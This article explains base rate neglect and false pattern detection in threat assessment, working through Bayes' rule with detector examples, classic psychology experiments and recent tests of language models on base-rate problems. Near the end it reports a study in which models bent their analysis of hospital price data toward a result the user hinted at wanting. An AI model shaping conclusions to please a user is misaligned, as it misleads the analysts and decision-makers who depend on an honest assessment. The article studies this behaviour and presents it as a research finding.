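# Base rate neglect and false pattern detection in AI-assisted threat assessment

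## Why are most alarms false when the threat is rare?

Threat assessment means deciding which cases in a large stream deserve attention because they may involve an attack, fraud or some other serious harm. Intelligence services screen reports and intercepted messages, banks screen payments, and company security teams screen events on their networks. Real threats usually make up a tiny share of these cases. That share is the base rate, the probability that a case is a threat before anyone examines it. It is also called prevalence in medicine and the prior probability in statistics.

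Two errors of judgement are especially harmful in threat assessment. Base rate neglect means focusing on the details of a case and giving too little weight to how rare such cases are. False pattern detection means inferring a link or trend that the data do not support. Psychologists documented both errors in people decades before engineers built language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and Claude, which learn from large bodies of text to interpret and produce language. Organisations now use these models to help sort possible threats, so it matters whether the models make the same errors and how much harm each error does when threats are rare.

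### From detector to action

Threat assessment starts with a detector, which may be a fixed rule (any transfer above a set sum to a new account), a statistical score, a sensor, or a neighbour who rings a tip line. The detector raises a flag, also called an alert or alarm. Triage is the first sorting of flagged cases into those closed and those passed on for investigation. An analyst investigates the remaining cases, pulls records, weighs innocent explanations against guilty ones and writes up a judgement. Someone with authority then acts on it by blocking a payment, cutting a computer off from the network or opening an inquiry.

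Language models can be used at any of these points. In detection, they score free text that fixed rules handle badly, such as tips, emails and field reports. In triage, they summarise an alert, assign it a severity or probability, and recommend closing or escalating it. Analysts use them to search records, propose links between cases and draft the assessment. An automatic rule may also act directly on a model's score, for example by holding a bank payment until an employee reviews it.

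Mistakes early in the chain are hard for the analyst at the end to see. If triage closes a real case, the analyst never sees it, and often nobody learns that it was real. False alarms are easier to notice because they create work for the team. Every team has an alert budget, the number of false alarms it can examine in a given time, and even a detector with excellent test results can use it up.

### The arithmetic

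Suppose 100,000 cases pass through a detector and 10 of them are real threats, a base rate of 1 in 10,000. The detector has a recall of 99%: it flags 99% of the real threats. Its false-positive rate, the share of harmless cases that it flags, is 1%. Rounded to whole cases, the results look like this:

| | Real threats | Harmless cases | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10 | 1,000 | 1,010 |
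| Not flagged | 0 | 98,990 | 98,990 |
| Total | 10 | 99,990 | 100,000 |

Of 1,010 alarms, 10 are real, so the detector's precision, the share of flagged cases that are real threats, is about 1%. The detector is working correctly, but the harmless group is so much larger than the dangerous one that 1% of it is far more cases than 99% of the dangerous one. The 99% figure is the chance that a real threat sets off an alarm. It is easily misread as the chance that an alarm is right, which is what an analyst with an alarm on the screen needs to know.

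Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answer, and its odds form is the easiest to use. The number of true alarms is the number of real threats times the recall. The number of false alarms is the number of harmless cases times the false-positive rate. Divide the first by the second and the result is

odds after the flag = odds before the flag × likelihood ratio

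where the likelihood ratio is recall divided by the false-positive rate. In the example the odds before the flag are 10 to 99,990, or 1 to 9,999. The likelihood ratio is 0.99 / 0.01 = 99. The odds after the flag are therefore 99 to 9,999, which is 1 to 101: one alarm in 102 is real. The flag is strong evidence, since it makes a threat 99 times as likely in terms of odds. It starts from a very low place.

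Running the rule backwards shows how good a detector would have to be. Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, a paper on the tools that US courts use to predict violence before trial, derives the requirement. For a target precision α at a base rate π, the likelihood ratio must be at least

[α / (1 − α)] × [(1 − π) / π]

For a precision of 50%, the first bracket equals 1, so the likelihood ratio only needs to equal the odds against a threat. The table also shows the highest false-positive rate that a detector with 99% recall could have and still reach the target precision, and the precision that the example detector, with its likelihood ratio of 99, would reach at each base rate.

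| Base rate | Likelihood ratio needed for 50% precision | False-positive rate allowed at 99% recall | Precision of the example detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 11% | 92% |
| 1% | 99 | 1% | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9,999 | about 0.01% | 1% |

A team that wants nine in ten alarms to be real needs a likelihood ratio nine times as high as the one that makes half of them real. That is 891 at a base rate of 1%, and about 90,000 at a base rate of 1 in 10,000.

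Overall accuracy, the share of all cases that a system sorts correctly, does not show how many alarms are false. The example detector is 99% accurate, but a rule that never raises an alarm would be 99.99% accurate while catching nothing, because only 10 cases in 100,000 are real threats. Test sets can also mislead. Researchers often include as many real cases as harmless ones, since real cases are scarce and a balanced set is convenient. On such a set, the odds that a case is real are 1 to 1 before the flag and 99 to 1 after it, so the same detector has a precision of 99%. Pollanen similarly complains that a judge cannot learn how often a high-risk label is correct from the "area under the curve", a popular score for how well a tool ranks risky cases above safe ones.

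Rescaling a detector's scores into probabilities that better match actual frequencies does not improve precision either. Pollanen proves that any rescaling that keeps cases in the same order leaves the likelihood ratio unchanged at the matching cut-off, because the same cases are still above it. Raising the cut-off may improve the ratio, but the detector will then miss more real threats. How many false alarms are justified to avoid one missed threat depends on the harm each causes.

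The other way to gain precision is to add a second check. Each stage of the chain starts from the base rate among the cases the previous stage flagged. In the example, triage starts from 1 in 102, a rate a hundred times higher than in the raw stream. A second check with a likelihood ratio of 99, whose errors were independent of the first detector's, would raise the odds from 1 to 101 to nearly even. That independence is hard to achieve. If the second check responds to the same feature that set off the first, it adds almost nothing, and a case flagged by both is still about 99% likely to be harmless.

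### How people handle base rates

*On the Psychology of Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1973) reports the best-known experiments on base rate neglect. One group of participants was told that psychologists had written short descriptions of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and a second group was told the reverse. Everyone then read the same five descriptions, supposedly drawn at random, and estimated the probability that each man was an engineer. One of the men, Jack, was described as careful, conservative, uninterested in politics and fond of carpentry and mathematical puzzles.

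By Bayes' rule, the second group's odds for the same description should be 5.44 times the first group's, or (70/30) ÷ (30/70), however strong the description is as evidence. If the first group says 50%, the second should say about 84%. The first group's answers averaged 50%, and the second group's averaged 55%.

The participants understood the proportions. When asked about a man they knew nothing about, the two groups correctly answered 30% and 70%. Kahneman and Tversky also described Dick, a married, able and well-liked man of thirty, in a sketch written to reveal nothing about his profession. Both groups answered 50%. The uninformative description led people to ignore a base rate that they had used correctly without it. An alert padded with names, times and places that fit a harmless case equally well could have the same effect on an analyst.

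Kahneman and Tversky's explanation was that people judge by resemblance, or "representativeness". In another of their studies, 114 psychology graduate students read a description of Tom W., an orderly and rather awkward science-fiction fan, and ranked the fields he might be studying. More than 95% ranked computer science above humanities and education, although another group estimated that humanities and education was about three times as large. They did so even though they expected predictions from the kind of personality tests behind the sketch to be right only 23% of the time.

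*The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments* (Bar-Hillel, 1977) showed that resemblance alone could not explain why people neglect base rates. The US Defense Department's research agency sponsored the report with military decisions in mind. In its central problem, 85% of a city's cabs are blue and 15% are green. A cab has hit someone at night, and a witness who identifies either colour correctly 80% of the time says it was green. Out of 100 cabs, the witness would correctly call 12 of the 15 green ones green and wrongly call 17 of the 85 blue ones green, so the chance that the cab was green is 12 in 29, or 41%. The participants' median answer was 80%, and only about a tenth of them came near 41%.

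People neglect the base rate in the cab problem even though it involves no stereotype and the testimony is not especially colourful. The lack of colour counts against a rival theory of the time, that people drop base rates because statistics are abstract while individual cases are vivid. A vivid cue, meaning a striking detail that draws more attention than it deserves as evidence, may well make neglect worse, but neglect can occur without one. Bar-Hillel proposed that people rank information by how relevant it seems and let the more relevant item crowd out the rest. In this case, a fact about the specific cab seems more relevant than a fact about cabs in general.

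If the proposal was right, people should use a base rate that they can read as a cause. Bar-Hillel tested this with a new version of the problem, in which one of two pumping motors had caused 85% of all past breakdowns and an imperfect testing device pointed to the other. The arithmetic was the same as in the cab problem, but this time the median answer was 40%. Other cover stories with the same numbers gave medians from 38% to 75%, so the effect is real but erratic. *The base-rate fallacy in probability judgments* (1980), Bar-Hillel's later journal article, gave the same explanation, that people neglect base rates that look coincidental when the competing evidence looks specific.

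That article treated the fallacy's existence and generality as settled. Koehler (1996), in *The base rate fallacy reconsidered*, disagreed on nearly every point. Koehler read the literature as showing that people almost always make some use of base rates, and that how much depends on the task. They use them more when they have learned them from experience, when the problem is stated in frequencies, and when the base rate is reliable and more informative than the details of the case. Koehler also questioned the standard people were judged against, arguing that applying Bayes' rule mechanically makes sense only if its assumptions hold and the person has the goal the experimenter intended. *Throwing out the baby with the bathwater* (1996), a commentary published alongside, called the critique persuasive but overstated, and defended both laboratory experiments and Bayes' rule as a standard.

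The 1973 data support Koehler on the narrow empirical point. The gap between 50% and 55% is small but statistically significant, so participants gave the base rate a little weight, though far less than they should have. Koehler's other point, that real-world base rates are ambiguous and unstable, applies especially to security work. Nobody knows exactly how many insiders are stealing data, because nobody counts the ones who get away with it. This uncertainty about the prior is no reason to assume it is high.

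### Whole numbers

Stating a problem differently might be a simple way to reduce base rate neglect. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995) argued in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* that people reason well with counts of events, which they have always encountered, and badly with percentages, which are a recent invention. In one of their problems, about breast cancer screening, 1% of women have cancer, and the test is positive for 80% of them and 9.6% of the rest. Stated as counts, 10 of every 1,000 women have cancer and 8 of them test positive, as do 95 of the other 990. The second version is easier because the reader only has to add 8 and 95 to find that 8 of the 103 positive tests, or 7.8%, are correct.

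Sixty students in Salzburg worked on 15 problems of this kind. They reasoned correctly in 16% of their answers when the problems used percentages and 46% when they used whole numbers. On a shorter version that needed less calculation, the figures were 28% and 50%. The gain comes from using counts that include the base rate, which researchers call natural frequencies. The 95 false positives already reflect how many healthy women there are, so nobody has to remember to multiply. Rewording a probability as a percentage of a group does not build in the base rate this way, and in a second study it brought no improvement.

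Later work found a smaller effect. *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018) cites a 2017 meta-analysis that put average success at 4% with probabilities and 24% with natural frequencies. In the paper's own experiment, many participants converted the whole numbers back into percentages, as they had been taught to do at school, which may be one reason three people in four still fail. In one of its problems, which has the same base rate as the detector above, 10 people in 100,000 are addicted to heroin. All ten have fresh needle marks, and so do 190 of the others. Needle marks multiply the odds of addiction more than 500 times, yet only 5% of the people who have them are addicted. *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning* (Chapman and Liu, 2009), a questionnaire study of 342 college students, found that natural frequencies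 mainly helped those who were already good with numbers. Printing "10 real alarms in 1,010" on an analyst's screen is probably worth doing, but it will not help everyone.

### Errors in the other direction

Misjudging base rates can also make people underestimate the chance that an alarm is real. The most common wrong method in Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's first study was to multiply the base rate by the recall and stop there. For the screening problem, that gives 0.8%, about a tenth of the right answer. An analyst who did the same with the example detector would estimate the chance that a flagged case is a real threat at 1 in 10,000, when it is actually 1 in 102.

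A correct prior can also become outdated. If an organised campaign raises the share of real threats in the stream from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, the detector will produce about 990 true alarms and 990 false ones. A triage team, human or machine, that has learned from experience that 99 in 100 alarms are false will then dismiss cases even though half of them are real. Experiments from the 1960s, which Bar-Hillel reviews, point to the same danger. When people were asked which of two populations a sample had come from, they typically revised their initial estimate less than Bayes' rule required. Telling an analyst or a model that threats are rare is therefore useful only if the figure fits the stream they are assessing at that stage of the chain.

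### Links that are not there

The examples so far assume that the cue is informative. The witness is right 80% of the time, and the detector can separate threats from harmless cases. In the second type of error, people read meaning into a cue that is uninformative.

The psychologist Loren Chapman named illusory correlation in 1967. *Illusory Correlation* (Watts, Smith and Lilienfeld, 2015) quotes the definition, which covers reports of a correlation that does not exist, is weaker than reported, or runs the other way. In Chapman's experiment, every word pair appeared equally often, yet students reported seeing related pairs such as "lion" and "tiger" more often than unrelated ones such as "hat" and "tiger", according to OpenJDM's teaching page *Illusory correlations*. They also reported seeing pairs more often when the pairs merely stood out.

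Chapman and Jean Chapman then applied the idea to a clinical test in which patients draw a person and a psychologist interprets the drawing. Watts and colleagues report that 91% of the clinicians they surveyed took odd-looking eyes as a sign that the patient was suspicious of others, although earlier studies had found no such link. The Chapmans next showed drawings to students with no clinical training. Each drawing came with statements about the patient's symptoms, which the Chapmans had assigned at random, so the drawings and symptoms were unrelated. The students still reported the same links as the clinicians, including the one between odd-looking eyes and suspiciousness.

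People who screen for threats all day have training and reason to be afraid. Training does not clearly protect against seeing false patterns, and fear can contribute to them. Watts and colleagues describe a 1976 study by Dowling and Graham that paired scales from a standard personality questionnaire with descriptions of behaviour, with no real association between them. Undergraduates saw a link for six of the ten descriptions, while graduate students who had taken a course on the questionnaire saw one for nine. In a 1989 experiment by Tomarken, Mineka and Cook, women saw pictures of snakes, spiders, flowers and mushrooms, each followed equally often by an electric shock, a tone or nothing. Those with a strong fear of snakes or spiders overestimated how often a shock followed the frightening pictures.

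These illusions grow out of what people already expect, but Hamilton and Gifford showed in 1976 that similar ones can form without prior expectations. Their participants read statements about members of two invented groups. The larger group had 18 good behaviours and 8 bad ones, and the smaller had 9 and 4, so the proportion of bad behaviour was 31% in both. In participants' answers, however, it was 34% for the large group and 44% for the small one. When Hamilton and Gifford made good behaviour the rare kind, participants associated good behaviour with the small group instead. People seem to associate rare behaviour with small groups, which is a concern for anyone whose job is to look for rare acts among members of small communities.

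It is debatable whether this last result is an error. Costello and Watts (2019), in *The Rationality of Illusory Correlation*, point out that participants were estimating the behaviour of whole groups from samples. A smaller sample provides less information, so a careful estimate based on it should stay closer to 50%. The classical formula for such cases adds one to the count and two to the sample size, which gives 9/28, or 32%, for the large group and 5/15, or 33%, for the small one. The formula therefore supports the direction of the participants' judgement, but it gives a gap of only about one percentage point, while the participants' gap was ten. Costello and Watts account for judgements like these by adding random noise in people's reasoning to their model. Their objection does not apply to the Chapmans' drawings, because random assignment had left no pattern to infer.

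Watts and colleagues trace illusory correlation to a habit of counting the wrong things. Judging whether a cue goes with a threat takes four numbers: threats with the cue, threats without it, harmless cases with it and harmless cases without it. People attend mostly to the first, because those cases are memorable and confirm what they suspected. Suppose that 4 of the 10 real threats in the example involved someone who had recently changed phones. An analyst who remembers those four may start to suspect that changing phones signals a threat. But if 40% of the harmless people (39,996 of them) had also recently changed phones, the cue is equally common in both groups. Its likelihood ratio is then 1, so it doesn't help the analyst tell threats from harmless people.

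Base rate neglect and false pattern detection need different corrections. Someone who neglects the base rate has a real cue, with a likelihood ratio of 99, but treats it as near-proof when it brings the chance of a threat to only about 1%. Supplying the correct base rate fixes that judgement. When someone sees a false pattern, the likelihood ratio is wrong, so the answer will be wrong even if the arithmetic is perfect. For example, an analyst who knew the base rate and applied Bayes' rule correctly, but mistakenly gave the change of phone a likelihood ratio of 20, would raise a flagged case from 1% to about 17%. The only way to correct this error is to count how often the cue appears among harmless cases, most of which never set off an alarm and so are not in the analyst's queue.

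## Do language models ignore base rates when a case is vivid?

Researchers have tested language models on classic base rate problems since at least 2022, and the early models often failed. Later models do much better on textbook probability questions. There is less evidence on how models perform in triage, where an alert usually comes with plenty of detail but no base rate.

A prompt can handle the base rate in three ways. Suppose a company's detector has flagged an employee who may be stealing data:

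| Task | What the prompt contains | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Stated rate | One session in 10,000 involves theft. The detector flags 99% of thefts and 1% of harmless sessions. | Apply Bayes' rule |
| Stated rate with a description | The same base rate, and a note that the employee copied files at 3 a.m. after a row with a manager | Judge how much the note proves, then combine it with the rate |
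| Missing rate | Only the note | Recall the rate, look it up or ask for it |

Triage usually resembles the missing-rate task. An alert typically lists an account, a time and the rule that fired, but not the share of similar alerts that proved real last year. A model cannot work out that share from general knowledge, because the share depends on the organisation, its detector and the stage of the chain. In the earlier example, the base rate was 1 in 10,000 for the detector but 1 in 102 for whoever triaged its alarms. A model can use the right figure only if someone puts it in the prompt or gives the model a way to find it.

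Most published tests are closer to the stated-rate task. They are self-contained puzzles with one accepted answer, so a program can mark them easily.

### Neglect by degrees

A model may use the base rate but give it too little weight. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, use a formula that captures this, named after the economist David Grether. In odds form it is

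odds after the evidence = (odds before)^α × (likelihood ratio)^β

Bayes' rule is the case where α and β both equal 1. An α between 0 and 1 pulls the starting odds towards even, which is base rate neglect, and an α above 1 gives the base rate too much weight. Similarly, a β below 1 gives the evidence too little weight, and a β above 1 gives it too much.

Under the formula, even slightly underweighting the base rate matters a lot when threats are rare. For a case flagged by the example detector, the correct estimate is about 1%. An α of 0.9 would raise it to 2.4%, an α of 0.5 to 50%, and an α of 0 to 99%. At a base rate of 10%, an α of 0.9 would change the estimate only from 92% to 93%. A test with moderate base rates can therefore miss a weakness that would do serious damage in a security queue.

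The results of Kahneman and Tversky's engineer-lawyer study can be put on the same scale. The odds given by the two groups of participants differed by a factor of about 1.22, instead of the 5.44 implied by Bayes' rule, which puts α at roughly 0.12.

### When the prompt states every figure

Talboy and Fuller (2023), in *Challenging the appearance of machine intelligence*, gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard a version of the breast cancer screening problem. The correct answer was 7.7%. In March 2023, GPT-3.5 applied Bayes' rule and got it right, while Bard answered 10%. In August, GPT-3.5 got it wrong and Bard got it right. GPT-4, tested only in August, was also correct.

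These results mainly show how erratic the 2023 models were. The prompt may also have encouraged mistakes. Its instructions were to "imagine you are a human without access to reference materials" and to answer without qualifications, which arguably called for human-like errors.

The paper explains Bard's wrong answer, 10%, as the rate of cancer in the population. That explanation cannot be right, because a positive result from a useful test makes cancer more likely. If 10% of the women had cancer, the correct answer would be higher than 10%.

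In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025) compared older and newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta on questions from the psychology literature. Ten of the questions tested beliefs, including whether a model extrapolates too far from past data or is overconfident. Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two correctly, its successor Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten, and the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash answered five. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus also gave mostly rational answers. On questions about preferences, however, such as choices between gambles, the larger and newer models gave more human-like and less rational answers.

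The models that Bini and colleagues tested are now old. Vitali and Banaji note in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) that language models had reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad problems by 2025. Newer models should easily be able to multiply a stated base rate by a stated likelihood ratio.

A language model's correct answer to the well-known screening problem is weak evidence of sound judgement. Textbooks and websites have printed the problem for decades, usually with its solution, so the model may simply reproduce the method from those sources. That would not help it apply the method to an alert, which doesn't look like an exam question.

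### When a description competes with the number

The worst published error rates come from Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Balancing Rigor and Utility*. Their test has 205 multiple-choice questions on eight biases, of which 40 concern base rates. Fifteen of the 40 state the relevant numbers and 25 do not. The paper pools the two kinds, so its error rates mix the task of weighing a description with the task of supplying a missing rate. Each model answered under an ordinary prompt, then with an instruction to look for cognitive biases in general, then with an instruction to look for the base rate fallacy in particular:

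| Model | Errors, ordinary prompt | Errors, told to look for any bias | Errors, told to look for the base rate fallacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 82.5% | 40.0% | 47.5% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 90.0% | 45.0% | 35.0% |
| LLaMA3-70B | 85.0% | 47.5% | 65.0% |

The test questions make the figures weaker evidence of base rate neglect than they first appear. In one question, 35% of a technology company's employees are engineers and 65% are salespeople. An employee has won the company's technology innovation competition, and the model must choose the winner's likely department. GPT-4 mentioned that there were more salespeople but chose engineering, on the grounds that the competition favoured engineering skills. The answer key lists sales, so Zhong and colleagues counted this as an error.

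By Bayes' rule, engineering is the better answer if an engineer is more than 1.86 times (65/35) as likely as a salesperson to win, which seems very likely for a technology competition. If engineers were five times as likely to win, there would be a 73% chance that the winner was an engineer. The question gives no likelihood ratio, and its answer key is correct only if we assume that winning the prize is almost no evidence of the winner's job.

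GPT-4 did choose sales when the prompt told it to look for the base rate fallacy. It ignored the prize, explaining that without other distinguishing information, the larger department was the more likely source. In terms of Grether's formula, the warning pushed β towards zero. Some of the fall in "errors" may therefore come from models ignoring good evidence, and a triage system that did the same would dismiss informative alerts.

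Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, ran a far larger test, collecting more than 2.8 million responses from 45 models. Psychologists helped write 220 scenarios covering eight biases. A program filled in names and numbers to create 25 versions of each scenario, and the researchers wrote every version at five levels of detail. Averaged over the biases, the share of responses consistent with a bias ranged from 17.8% for OpenAI's o4-mini to 57.3% for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model.

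Those averages do not measure base rate neglect, which was not one of the eight categories. Two of the categories come close. Availability bias means judging how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind, and a typical item mentions a frightening story about a flight before asking whether to fly or drive. Representativeness bias means judging by resemblance, as Kahneman and Tversky's participants did with Tom W. The models differed sharply between the two:

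| Model | Biased responses, availability | Biased responses, representativeness |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 2% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 11% | 59% |

The availability results are the best evidence so far that a vivid story doesn't always sway a model. When Gemma 2 9B, a fairly small model, read about a recent plane crash, it replied that such stories are anecdotes and that flying is statistically one of the safest ways to travel. But the safety of air travel is unusually well known, and the model only had to repeat it. A model assessing last month's alerts at a particular bank would have no comparable fact to repeat.

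The representativeness results overstate the models' bias. In one example, the model is told that one of two people is an electrician and the other a therapist. One wears overalls and boots, and the other wears dress trousers and a shirt. Knipper and colleagues count it as biased to pick the person in dress clothes as the therapist, on the grounds that the two are equally likely. That is true before considering the clothes, but if electricians wear overalls more often than therapists do, the clothes are evidence. With even starting odds, any likelihood ratio above 1 makes the person in dress clothes more likely to be the therapist. A model that answers "probably the one in dress clothes" is therefore following Bayes' rule. A model that claims certainty is not, but the scoring does not distinguish between these answers.

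The wording of the prompt also mattered. Across all models, resistance to the vivid anecdotes rose from 72% with the barest prompts to 87% with the more detailed ones. Resistance to stereotypes fell from 44% to 40% when the prompt added basic context and restated the question, possibly because the addition drew attention to the stereotype. It then rose to about 50% with fuller instructions. A program extracted each answer by matching strings of text and checking whether nearby words were positive or negative, so some scores may reflect misread responses.

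*CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is better suited to the question. The researchers gave three models released in 2024 (GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B) each question twice, once with a feature meant to trigger a bias and once without it. The models answered on an 11-point scale from 0% to 100%. For the judgement biases, the trigger lowered the average answer by 4.3 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini, 7.7 for Llama and 2.7 for Qwen. About a fifth of responses moved by more than one step on the scale, which was the study's definition of a biased response.

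These averages cover 30 kinds of bias, from base rate neglect to the sunk cost fallacy, and upward and downward shifts can cancel out. The paper's "Base-rate & Probabilistic Reasoning" category also combines the engineers and lawyers problem with the Linda problem. Linda is a fictional woman whose description makes her sound like a political activist. People often rate "bank teller and active feminist" as more probable than "bank teller", but it can't be, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Recognizing this mistake doesn't require a base rate, so a model could solve the Linda problem and still neglect base rates everywhere else.

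Huang and colleagues also found that instructions to avoid bias lowered accuracy on this family of judgements by 4.4 percentage points on average. Zhong and colleagues obtained large gains from warnings, but the two papers define accuracy differently. Zhong and colleagues compare each answer with a disputable key, while Huang and colleagues check whether it matches the model's own answer without the trigger. Neither paper measures how far answers are from the Bayesian answer. Bini and colleagues found a modest improvement when they told models to act as rational investors, but adding further useful information to that instruction did not help.

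Huang and colleagues tested a more technical remedy, and their results are just as hard to interpret. They subtracted a "bias direction" from the activations of Llama and Qwen, which are the numbers each network computes as it processes text. This reduced biased responses by 26% to 32%. Subtracting random directions worked almost as well, so the effect may not be specific to the bias direction. Subtracting the bias direction for judgement biases also lowered Qwen's score across tests of general ability by 19 percentage points.

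### When the model has to supply the rate

Talboy and Fuller also removed all the numbers from the screening problem and still asked for a numerical answer. Both GPT models answered 10%, and Bard answered 80%. The test's recall in this problem is usually 80%, so Bard seems to have given recall instead of precision. Talboy and Fuller counted all three answers as wrong because the correct figure is 7.7%. But that figure depends on the numbers they had removed, and 10% is a reasonable guess without them. A better response would have requested how common cancer is in the group and how often the test gives a false alarm.

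Another of Talboy and Fuller's questions shows how easily a test of this kind can go wrong. They described Steve, a shy and helpful man, and asked the models which of five professions he was likely to have. The models chose librarian. According to the paper, the rational answer is that all five are equally likely, because the question gives no base rates. But some professions employ far more people than others, and a model trained on enough text has some information about which, so assuming equal numbers also neglects the base rate.

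The 25 questions without numbers in Zhong and colleagues' test have the same structure. One describes Sarah, who buys lottery tickets and enjoys mathematical puzzles, and asks whether she is more likely to be a supermarket cashier or a mathematics professor. Cashiers vastly outnumber mathematics professors, but the model has to supply that fact itself.

Zhong and colleagues repeated their test with an extra option, "I am not sure which choice is the best to select." Of these experiments, this one comes closest to letting a model ask for the missing rate. On the 40 base rate questions, GPT-4 chose the option 20% of the time under the ordinary prompt and 72.5% of the time when the prompt told it to look for cognitive biases in general. Wrong answers fell from 65% to 15%, and correct ones from 15% to 12.5%. In triage, each "not sure" goes to a human analyst, so a model that often gives this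 answer would take up a lot of the team's time.

Vitali and Banaji tested whether models can combine their own base-rate estimate with new evidence. They told GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet that a man and a woman work at the same hospital and that one is a doctor and the other a nurse. Each model estimated the chance that the man was the doctor. The researchers then told it that the man (or, in other trials, the woman) had recently performed surgery, and asked for a new estimate. The model also estimated what share of doctors and what share of nurses of that person's sex perform surgery. The researchers used these figures to calculate the answer Bayes' rule implies and compared it with the model's second estimate. They collected 420 responses from each model and compared them with data from 294 people in an earlier study.

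Both models came close to the Bayesian answer, as the people did, but a model that ignored the base rate completely would also have passed. In at least 99% of trials, the models put the share of nurses who perform surgery at exactly 0%. That makes the likelihood ratio infinite, so the surgeon must be the doctor whether the starting estimate was 30% or 70%. Evidence in threat assessment is rarely this conclusive.

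The order of the questions affected the models more than the people. When Claude estimated the shares of doctors and nurses first, all 210 of its final estimates were 100%. When those questions came last, its median estimate was 95%. Making a model write down its assumptions before judging can evidently change its judgement.

In later experiments, Vitali and Banaji asked the models to judge someone who had applied Bayes' rule much as the models had. The models condemned that person, as people do, but more strongly. The scenarios involved gender stereotypes, so the result may not extend to rates of card fraud. It is a reason for caution about asking a model to review an analyst's reasoning when the base rate concerns a social group.

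Scholten, Rebholz and Hütter (2024), in *Metacognitive Myopia in Large Language Models*, argue that models might get unstated rates wrong because they can learn the patterns in their training text accurately but have no means of checking how that text came to be written. They list base rate neglect as one of five resulting symptoms. Applied to security, the theory would predict that a model overestimates how often copying files at night means theft, even if it learned perfectly from its training text. People write about an employee copying files at night mainly when it turns out to be theft, and nobody writes about the thousands of nights when an engineer was finishing a project. The theory is plausible, but it still needs an experiment that compares models' unprompted estimates with real rates.

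### How far new information moves an estimate

In triage, a model usually revises its assessment as records come in and colleagues add comments. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) measured how much one added sentence changes a model's estimate. It tested 15 setups, which included recent models such as GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each test item was a short description of an everyday scene, with a claim about the scene, one sentence that strengthens the claim and one that weakens it. For instance, wet ground and umbrellas suggest rain, but less so if there is a water-splashing festival nearby.

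In all 15 setups, the estimates moved in the right direction by an average of 16.1 to 28.9 percentage points. Jhang also tested two ways of introducing the sentence, either as something the model had learned or as something that "someone said". The second wording reduced the movement by 2.0 to 8.9 points in 13 of the 15 setups. It is sensible to give hearsay less weight, but in some setups the second wording also made more of the estimates move the wrong way, which discounting alone cannot explain.

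When threats are rare, an estimate can move in the right direction and still move much too far. Starting from 1 in 10,000, an increase of 16 points would require a likelihood ratio of about 1,900, and the example detector's ratio is only 99. The study cannot show whether the models moved too far, because Jhang's scenes were not rare events and the material did not include a correct size for each update. However, models asked for a single number often gave one at the very end of the scale. This is dangerous at low base rates because if a model rounds 1 in 10,000 down to 0%, Bayes' rule keeps the estimate at zero whatever evidence arrives later.

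Cheng and colleagues studied longer chains of evidence, taken from trials between 1674 and 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. They split each trial into pieces of testimony and revealed them in three rounds to a model acting as the court. The six models included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The most incriminating evidence came first in one version and last in the other.

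Without being told how to reason, the models behaved roughly as Bayes' rule requires. Stronger evidence changed their estimates more. The larger models' estimates of guilt correlated moderately with the calculated ones, and the smaller models' estimates matched them less closely.

Under Bayes' rule, the order of the evidence should make no difference once the court has heard all of it. Cheng and colleagues report that order affected every model, and that telling the models to follow Bayes' rule did not eliminate the effect. They liken the pattern to a primacy effect, in which early evidence influences how later evidence is interpreted. The paper's most striking numbers come from the first round, after which GPT-5, when told to follow Bayes' rule, convicted in 87% of cases if the incriminating evidence came first and in 22% if it came last. This gap does not measure the order effect, because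 GPT-5 had read different evidence in the two versions at that point and a large gap was appropriate.

An alert often begins with its most alarming element, such as the name of the rule that fired, and gives the innocent explanations later. If order affects triage as it affected these trials, that layout would make escalation more likely. A team can easily check this by reversing the order of the fields and running the same alerts again. The Old Bailey experiment varied the order of the evidence but not the starting probability, so it does not show whether the models gave the base rate its proper weight.

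### Alarming details that prove nothing

The most direct test of a vivid cue would be to add an alarming detail to a case file and measure how much the model's estimate changes. If the detail is equally common among real threats and harmless cases, the estimate should not change. None of the experiments above runs this test with a threat file and a known base rate.

Some studies come close to testing this. Knipper and colleagues use vivid stories about frightening flights, but the right answer is common knowledge. In one question, Huang and colleagues ask how likely a new piece of diagnostic equipment is to fail, after mentioning that another company's product recently did. That failure is a striking detail of doubtful relevance, much like a news report of an attack elsewhere. But it may give a little information about how difficult the business is, so it isn't clear that the estimate should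 stay the same.

Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, tested a different kind of irrelevant cue, a hint about the result the user wanted. They created artificial data on prices at 50 hospitals, 18 of which had been through a merger, so that they knew the merger's true effect in advance. Fourteen models analysed the data, sometimes with a neutral request and sometimes with the hint. The hint shifted the models' conclusions, and the models that were most accurate under the neutral request often shifted the most.

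This complicates the encouraging trend in Bini and colleagues' results, where larger and newer models made fewer errors of belief. Those questions had fixed answers, whereas the hospital data could be analyzed in several defensible ways. Allen and Peterson suggest that a more capable model can identify more of these methods, which gives it more ways to reach the result a manager wants. Case files leave similar room for interpretation, but a manager's hope for a particular result differs from an alarming detail about a suspect, so the finding applies to threat assessment only by analogy.

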